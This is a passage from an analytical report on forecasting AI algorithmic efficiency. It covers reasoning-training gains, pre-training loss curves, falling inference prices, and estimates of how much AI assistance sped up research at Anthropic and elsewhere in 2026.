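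Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. A tenfold gain would then combine a roughly threefold gain from each. A forecaster who holds the computation per answer fixed should count only the gain from training, and even that may be slightly too high because answers were also longer with thinking switched off.

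Whether reasoning training saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose reasoning multiplies the compute needed for each answer by 30, and the alternative is a pre-training run with ten times as much compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, the alternative produces a model 2.8 times as large, which uses 2.8 times as much compute per answer. If reasoning training itself takes little compute, the reasoning model uses less in total until its answers have consumed about ten times the compute of the original training run. After that, the larger model would have used less. Training-based estimates such as Scher's, which score models at their highest effort, are therefore a better guide to who can build a capable model than to how much compute it takes to use one widely.

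### The loss curves as a test

Outsiders could only guess which base models the early reasoning models used until Pachocki published OpenAI's pre-training losses on November 22, 2026. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's on December 4 and set both companies' losses against Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's index below come from 机器之心, and the public scores come from Epoch AI:

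| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

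Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while Anthropic's index rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's but scored only 10 points higher. It had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet scored below both o1 and o3. The four models rank in the same order on the public index, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

If OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further, the two share a pre-trained model and must have the same pre-training loss, so matching losses are unsurprising. But the match does support an assumption that Ho and Berg had to make in 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They assumed this mainly because Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an upgraded version. If they were right, we would expect the two Claude models to have identical losses.

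The public index also allows a rough check of the tenfold estimate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on it and 1.05 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so one unit is about 23 points. Using that study's average value for the benefit of compute, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points. The gain from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet is therefore equivalent to a 7-fold increase in compute, and the gain from GPT-4o's November 2024 version to o1 is equivalent to a 25-fold increase. Using the study's range of values instead of the average puts the second figure between 15- and 90-fold. These estimates are compatible with Ho and Berg's, but they also include any other post-training improvements. For example, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which has no reasoning mode, scored 3 to 4 points higher than its predecessor at the same loss.

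OpenAI's full curve suggests that capability improved for years while loss barely changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

The loss curve does not show that pre-training efficiency stood still, because it omits compute, and a developer can use an efficiency gain to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the loss. Toby Ord, quoted by thezvi, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Neither of these doubts about the loss measurements matters much for models that share a pre-trained base.

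According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, but that the capability index had sped up much less. A fixed conversion from loss to capability would therefore have overestimated progress in 2026, after underestimating it in earlier years.

### What forecasts of perplexity could not capture

Forecasters had predicted perplexity itself fairly well. In February 2021 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened questions on the best scores that models trained without extra data would reach two years later. On WikiText-103, the community forecast was 15.5 and the result was 14.8. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the median forecast was 21 and the result was 20.25. Both forecasts were slightly pessimistic, by four or five months of progress if algorithms alone lower perplexity by about 10 percent a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated.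 But the rule against extra data excluded the largest models of the time, so these questions tested forecasts for only a narrow set of research models.

Also in 2021, Matthew Barnett fitted a straight line to language models' results on public benchmarks of this kind and, in his post *Forecasting progress in language models*, predicted "human-level" performance within a decade. He described this as a simple regression rather than his considered view, and saw credible reasons to doubt it. A commenter pointed out that models might improve more slowly at predicting patterns across long stretches of text than at local prediction, which makes up most of the average.

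Barnett's deadline is 2031, so the prediction is still open. But even an accurate forecast of perplexity would have missed the gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3, which happened with almost no change in loss. The extrapolation assumed a stable relationship between how well a model predicts text and how well it does other tasks. Reasoning training changed that relationship by getting more capability out of the same pre-trained model.

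### A break in the trend or a one-time gain

Forecasts depend on whether reasoning training raised capabilities once or made them grow faster. Suppose pre-training efficiency triples each year and reasoning training adds a single tenfold gain. Over two years the total is 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year, which is close to Ho's best guess for the overall rate. Extrapolating that rate gives another 90-fold gain over the next two years, but if pre-training efficiency keeps tripling and the reasoning gain isn't repeated, the gain would be 9-fold.

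Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at April 8, 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, an increase of 85 percent.

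The bent line fitted better than a single straight one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line fitted better in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the penalty. The 90 percent interval for the increase runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so the data favor some acceleration but leave its size uncertain. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the researchers did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve.

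The estimated interval for the date of the bend, March 2023 to August 2024, ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Those models could still explain the bend, because the fit required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. By September 2024 the steeper line was about 3 points above a continuation of the older one, so a 3-point jump that month, followed by growth at the steeper rate, would have put later models on the same line. The actual record rose about 4 points, from 132.3 to 136.4, when o1-mini came out.

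A later analysis by Epoch AI allowed for a jump. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a given date, scored each on how well it predicted the next six months, and then moved the date forward. On three of four capability measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which supports both a one-time gain and a change of pace. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and forecasters could not have drawn the line for reasoning models until several such models existed.

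The scores after o1 also suggest that the gains were more than a single jump. From o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record on the public index rose from 142.3 to 154.0, or about 12.7 points a year. That is above the earlier rate of 8.3, even though the period begins after the first reasoning models had made their gains. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

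Some of this faster growth may still be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that the figure for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, was between 10 and 100 percent. Raising reinforcement-learning compute from 10 to 100 percent of pre-training compute increases total training compute only 1.8-fold, but the next tenfold increase would multiply the total 5.5-fold. Developers could therefore expand reasoning training at first with a relatively small increase in total compute, but continuing at that pace would soon require much larger budgets or more efficient methods.

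The acceleration may also be narrower than the indexes suggest. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have focused their training, so their agreement is weak evidence of a general change. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

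Growth remained above its old rate in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were then advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But pre-training loss was also falling quickly by then, so the continued growth does not show how much reasoning training was still contributing.

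## Forecasts from the falling price of a fixed level of performance

Training-based rates leave out the cost of running a finished model, which rose steeply once models began to reason before answering. Prices reflect that cost and are easier to collect than training compute, because developers publish what they charge per token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than threefold a year, with most central estimates between 5- and 50-fold. Part of that fall has causes other than better algorithms, and the most careful attempt to remove them leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

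### How a price trend is built

Researchers build price trends the way Scher's catch-up lines are built, but with price in place of training compute. They pick a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Epoch AI did this in March 2025 for six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and human preference. Its target scores came from models that had set a record on each benchmark. Each price was an average of a model's input and output prices, with input weighted three times as heavily as output.

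The resulting rates ran from 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, the rate was 40-fold. That line has six models on it:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
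| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 310-fold in the 21 months between the first and last models, or 27-fold a year. The fitted rate is higher because the fitted line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's.

The price also fell unevenly, which an annual rate doesn't show. It dropped 46-fold between late February and early May 2024, then hardly moved for seven months, although the cheapest qualifying model became much better over that time. A forecaster who applied the 40-fold annual rate in May would have expected a price of about 1.5 cents by December, an eighth of the actual price.

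The fastest price declines, which reached 900-fold a year, all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI warned that they might not persist. When the researchers excluded data from before that date, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

### Whether the fastest falls lasted

Later work supports the warning. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That is a 13-fold fall each year, about a quarter of the 2025 study's median and a fifteenth of its median for data after January 2024. The comparison is inexact because the newer study uses the cost of answering a question and includes reasoning models, while the older one used the price per token and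 excluded them.

The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is first reached. According to the report's figures, as given in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost falls about 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter after two years. These rates are equivalent to falls of about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly, the cost falls about 350-fold over the two years, while a forecaster who extended the opening rate would have predicted a fall of about 5,600-fold. The pattern is pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks.

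This slowdown with age probably explains some of the acceleration in the 2025 study, because the study covered the newest milestones only in their early phase, when prices fall fastest. It cannot explain all of it, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 even for performance levels that models had reached before then.

Prices can still fall very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The price fell roughly 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. But this rate comes from one pair of models, and it is measured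 from the point when this level of performance was most expensive.

The rate of decline also differs between subjects. Costs fell 39 to 43 percent a quarter on the game-based puzzles (7- to 9-fold a year) and 50 to 52 percent a quarter on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year). A forecast based on mathematics, where reasoning training has worked especially well, would therefore be too optimistic for some other tasks.

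Roodman and Bye describe the 13-fold rate as covering five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the measurements begin in 2023 and that the earlier part of the curve is extrapolated from the newer trend and outside research.

Before that report came out, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a 10-fold annual fall continued, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The later 13-fold figure is slightly above the estimated range, but it does not test the projection because it mostly covers years before February 2026. The article also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Models below some size may be too small for broad abilities however developers train them, and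 distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

### Why the price per token can mislead

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so it can fall even when the price per token rises. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent accuracy in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A trend in token prices would show AI getting more expensive over those eight months, even though the cost of reaching this score fell at a rate of about fivefold a year.

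Reasoning models often cause the opposite error, because their tokens can be cheap but their answers are much longer. Epoch AI checked its 2025 trends against the cost of running whole evaluations and found broadly similar declines. In the case with the largest gap, token price fell 400-fold a year and total cost fell 200-fold. However, Epoch had already excluded the reasoning models, for which the gap would probably be largest.

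Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025, therefore price a complete run of each benchmark. They took token prices from archived web pages between April 2024 and November 2025, used the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied by the tokens the model had used. They then fitted

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) − r × t

Here t is the date in years and the score is a fraction between 0 and 1. The middle term adjusts for better models usually costing more to run, and e^r is the factor by which cost falls each year at a fixed score. The main fits leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

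The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points, the interval is wide enough to include no decline. The paper summarizes the overall decline as 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes the difference from Epoch AI's 2025 figures to counting whole runs, starting a year later, and including almost ten times as many models in each fit.

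As in the other studies, how fast costs fall depends on the level of performance. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so a single average is a poor guide to how quickly any particular capability will become cheaper.

The price of old capabilities can also fall while the price of new ones rises. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of a run fixed roughly halves the measured rate of improvement, so about half of the progress on that test accompanied higher spending on each answer.

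### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

A price includes the seller's profit margin, and a developer with few rivals can charge far more than a model costs to run. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Any company with suitable chips can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price close to the cost. They treat the fall in open-model prices as the technical part, and the ratio of the overall fall to that figure as the effect of competition. They then divide out the falling price of hardware. What remains is the algorithmic part, which includes better data and distillation:

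| Step | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fall, all record-setting models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Annual fall, open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ratio of the two, attributed to competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic part, as published | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Algorithmic part, dividing by 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The last two rows differ because they use different rates of decline in hardware cost. The paper assumes that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30 percent a year, so it multiplies 4.6 by 0.7 to get 3.2. But the title of its hardware source gives a 30 percent improvement in performance per dollar, which lowers the cost by only 23 percent. Dividing 4.6 by 1.3 gives 3.5. The difference is small compared with the published figure's 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

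The competition row is harder to accept. A model's token price is the same on every benchmark, so shrinking margins should lower the cost of both tests by about the same proportion. The estimated factors are 1.15 on one and 2.5 on the other, which suggests that the ratio reflects something besides margins. Closed models may have improved faster than open ones at mathematics, in which case the calculation counts some technical progress as competition. The intervals are also wide enough that much of the difference between the two factors could be noise.

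The choice of models affects the estimate more than either adjustment. When the fit includes every open model, not only those that improved on cost or score, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score falls just 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, the algorithmic factor is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers design many models for speed or for other tasks, so a fit to all of them understates what is possible. That is reasonable, but the threefold figure then describes the most economical models, not the typical one.

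An earlier online post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removes the effect of hardware in another way. It compares the prices of older and newer open models at nearly the same time, in mid-2025, when providers were running all of them on current chips. One version of the analysis gives an annual factor of 3 to 4, and another gives about 12. These factors are based on token prices, and the price of input tokens was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. The slower rate is more relevant for reasoning models, which produce many output tokens.

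Hardware may also have improved more for running models than a count of arithmetic operations suggests, since speed depends on memory and the connections between chips as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If the same extra gain had applied in 2024 and 2025 at no additional cost, the algorithmic part on GPQA Diamond would fall from 3.5 to about 2. This calculation is only illustrative, because the finding covers a later year and measures capacity, not price.

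Forecasters need to separate competition from technical progress because competition can lower a price only to the cost of supply, while technical progress may continue to lower it. In the post, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the 100- to 1,000-fold annual falls to competition and other nontechnical causes, and they saw the overall decline already slowing toward the rate for open models. Epoch AI had looked for falling margins in its own data and found no clear evidence of them. Roodman and Emberson suggest that a developer charges a scarcity premium while no rival offers the same ability, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start.

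AI developers were still competing on price in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the best models has narrowed and that developers increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks. Part of the price decline in trends that include 2026 may therefore be another temporary effect of shrinking margins.

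### Capability per parameter

Much of the technical gain comes from smaller models matching the performance of larger ones. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for that token, so a model that performs equally well using half as many parameters per token costs about half as much to run. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" that capability per parameter grows exponentially.

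They also calculated a price trend, which Vonng reports in *A price list for 2036*. The lowest price for GPT-3.5-level performance was $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024. This 267-fold fall means the price halved every 2.6 months on average, or fell about 25-fold a year. Epoch AI's dataset lists the August 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.13, a weighted average of its prices for reading and writing text. At that price, the fall is about 150-fold and the halving time is 2.9 months.

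The price of GPT-3.5-level performance did not keep halving every 2.6 months. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model to match GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test cost 10 cents in August 2024. At that rate, the price would have fallen to 2 cents by early February 2025, but it was still 7 cents. The price decline for an old capability can therefore slow sharply even while newer capabilities are becoming cheaper very quickly. However, half a year is a short test, and the slowdown does not show that capability per parameter grew more slowly. Developers may have had little reason to build still smaller models of that quality when prices were already below 10 cents.

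### Whether prices confirm the training-side rate

The algorithmic part of the price trend, 3.2-fold a year, is close to the threefold rate for pre-training. Tadepalli treats the two as agreeing and combines them in an October 2026 model of how AI could speed up AI research. The model needs the rate at which a fixed amount of compute can do more work on a fixed set of tasks. Prices come closest to measuring this, so they receive half the weight, and three training-side estimates share the rest:

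| Estimate | Log of annual factor | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-model prices on GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Pre-training of language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Training of image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Pooled | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

The pooled figure is the weighted average of the logarithms:

½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) ≈ 0.92

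This is a factor of 2.5 a year (95 percent range 1.5 to 7.5), or a halving time of 9 months. The weights are a matter of judgment. Tadepalli acknowledges that the price estimate covers few open models over a short period. He uses the training-side figures because they cover about a decade and measure compute directly.

The agreement between prices and pre-training is weak evidence for either rate. The price estimate's interval, 1.5 to 6.8, is wide enough to also include the sixfold annual gain that researchers found by joining benchmarks. The pre-training estimate also covers a different period and kind of performance (text prediction up to 2023) from the price estimate (benchmark scores in 2024 and 2025). One of the three training-side estimates, the scale-independent gain, does not agree with the price estimate.

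There is also no simple reason to expect the two rates to be equal. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a threefold saving in training compute would make the model only about 1.7 times smaller and cheaper to run. Conversely, a 3.2-fold annual saving in running costs would correspond to a tenfold saving in training compute, which is also Ho's best guess for the overall rate. The same price data can therefore seem to support either a threefold or a tenfold rate, depending on how a forecaster converts them.

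Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, either by distilling a large model into a small one or by training a small model on far more text than that rule recommends. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. Prices would then fall even without a better algorithm. Better software for running models also lowers prices without reducing training compute. Extra training and better software speed up the fall in prices relative to the training-side rate, while the square-root relationship slows it, so the two rates may match partly because these effects happen to cancel.

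Prices still narrow the range of plausible rates. They make it unlikely that the efficiency of running models improves 100-fold a year for long, and the lower end of the estimate for the most economical open models is slightly above the 1.3-fold a year that Cotra assumed for training. Within that range, a forecast's conclusion can depend on which evidence it uses. Tadepalli divides the pooled rate of 0.92 by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. In the model, efficiency gains can sustain an acceleration only if this ratio is above 1. The ratio would be 1.36 with the price estimate alone and 0.78 with the average of the three training-side estimates.

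## Forecasts that the rate itself would rise

Extrapolating any constant annual factor, whether threefold or tenfold, assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at the same pace. Some forecasters expected the pace to rise because AI systems would start doing part of the research. Davidson's 2023 model included this feedback, and the AI Futures Project built its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, around it. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and that AI was a large part of the reason. It is far less clear how much faster its algorithmic efficiency was improving.

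Forecasters usually express the feedback as a multiplier, m, on the pace of progress. At a multiplier of 2, a developer makes two years of ordinary progress in one year. If g is the annual factor without the speed-up, the new one is

g_new = g^m

A threefold annual gain becomes 5.2-fold at a multiplier of 1.5 and ninefold at a multiplier of 2.

### What AI 2027 assumed

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems for research. In early 2026, these systems make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them. This multiplier rises to about 2 by the end of that year, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March 2027 and about 50 in September 2027. It applies only to algorithmic progress, and it grows much more slowly than the amount of AI labor because OpenBrain has limited compute for experiments.

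Applying a multiplier also requires a starting rate. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated one in May 2025 in rough notes for an update of its timeline forecast. He excluded distillation where he could because he was interested in progress at the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 did better on benchmarks than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, with about a sixth of the training compute, from which he calculated a gain of at least 2.8-fold a year. Comparisons of successive models in Alibaba's Qwen family suggested about fourfold, but ranged from no gain to tenfold. Gains in mathematics and coding seemed to exceed tenfold.

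Lifland settled on a fourfold rate, then raised it to 6.3-fold, a third higher on a logarithmic scale, to allow for algorithms that save more compute at larger scales. He was very unsure how large this adjustment should be. Anson Ho and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had given him estimates equivalent to about 4.5-fold.

Seven months later, the main estimate in *Rosetta Stone* was sixfold. Lifland's starting rate looks better than the threefold trend as a forecast of benchmark performance, but the close match is partly luck. A quarter of his rate, on a logarithmic scale, came from his allowance for scale-dependent gains, which *Rosetta Stone* assumed did not exist. The paper's range of 1- to 50-fold would also have included almost any reasonable guess.

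Lifland expected progress to slow down without help from AI. He projected that from 2028 growth in the number of frontier researchers would fall from 50 percent a year to 10 percent, and growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold a year to 1.55-fold by 2031. His forecast of an acceleration therefore required AI to speed up progress by more than these declines slowed it.

### How the scenario's authors graded it

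In early 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 meant that reality had kept up with the scenario and 0.5 meant that it had moved half as fast. Combining the results by category gave 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent, but they trusted that figure less because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. In August 2026 they put the overall pace at about 75 percent.

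These grades are weak evidence about efficiency. The predictions covered matters such as compute, benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. Efficiency affects benchmark scores and time horizons, but so do larger training runs, and revenue also depends on customers. The authors came closest to grading the research speed-up when they assessed a passage in which OpenBrain's new model is great at helping with AI research. They wrote that real AI systems in 2025 were helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of the work.

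The grades for 2025 mainly test the trend from which the acceleration was supposed to start. They could not have tested the acceleration itself, because the scenario's multiplier first becomes large in 2026.

By the time of the first grading, the authors had also become less confident in the feedback. The December 2025 version of their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, with a median of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. The shift came mostly from changes in how they modeled AI's contribution to research, and less from new evidence about AI systems. The new model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and interpret results. Faster coding helps less and less as a company runs short of compute for its experiments, so a large acceleration requires AI with good research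 taste too.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Several forecasts and estimates from 2026 concern the speed of researchers' work rather than the speed of progress. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. He expected a smaller overall effect because engineering is only part of research. According to thezvi, he forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

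Anthropic was reporting much larger figures for its own staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, Greenblatt questioned a claim of fourfold productivity. Mythos is a Claude model in a larger size class than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought this very unlikely, and said that if he believed it, he would radically shorten his forecasts.

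Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the coding tools alone must still have more than doubled researchers' output.

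A standard economic model shows how he could get from 8 to 2. Suppose that research output is proportional to

(code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of coding. If s is one-third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. A larger s gives a larger gain. The result depends on the assumption about quality, though, and an engineer who can produce code almost for free has less reason to keep it short or to write only what matters. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree.

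Even if researchers' output really did double, the pace of progress would not necessarily double, because their experiments also need compute. Finding the pace of progress therefore required measuring the models themselves.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR did this for one company in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The data included training compute, staff numbers, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the history of algorithmic efficiency in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.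 No earlier study of efficiency had comparable access, though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate does not cover work with vague goals or results that are hard to check, where METR was less certain how much had changed.

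The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of method, which the confidence interval doesn't include.

Progress was already fast in the comparison period. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter gives the slope of METR's newer trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier slope at about 15 points a year, almost exactly the pace Epoch AI found on the public index after it accelerated in April 2024. Before then, the public index had risen 8.3 points a year. If the two scales are as similar as their scores for individual models suggest, Anthropic's progress in 2026 was about three and a half times as fast as the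 industry's in 2022 and 2023.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to capability as before, and the finding does not rule out a contribution from extra experiments. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by assisting human researchers and only slightly by working alone. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

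The employees' estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. These answers came from interviews and informal polls. If they were accurate, most of the extra productivity was not turning into better models, or at least not yet.

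Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything confidential, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that METR said had several plausible interpretations and that its staff disagreed about.

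Anthropic's own estimates lend METR's figure some support. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The size of the speedup mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for accelerating research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it.

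### How the forecasts compare

The published speed-ups refer to different things:

| What becomes faster | Period | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in *AI 2027* | early 2026 | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress in *AI 2027* | end of 2026 | about 2 |
| Research engineering, Greenblatt's estimate | early 2026 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Overall speed-up, Greenblatt's forecast | 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
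| Researchers' output, inferred from code | mid-2026 | more than 2 |
| Anthropic employees' productivity, self-reported | autumn 2026 | about 12 |
| Anthropic's model capabilities, METR's estimate | October 2026 | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Greenblatt's forecast looks too low, although the top of his range reaches the bottom of METR's. Thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and considers the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* forecasters had lowered their expectations for AI-assisted research in December 2025, but within a year their original multiplier looked about right for at least one company.

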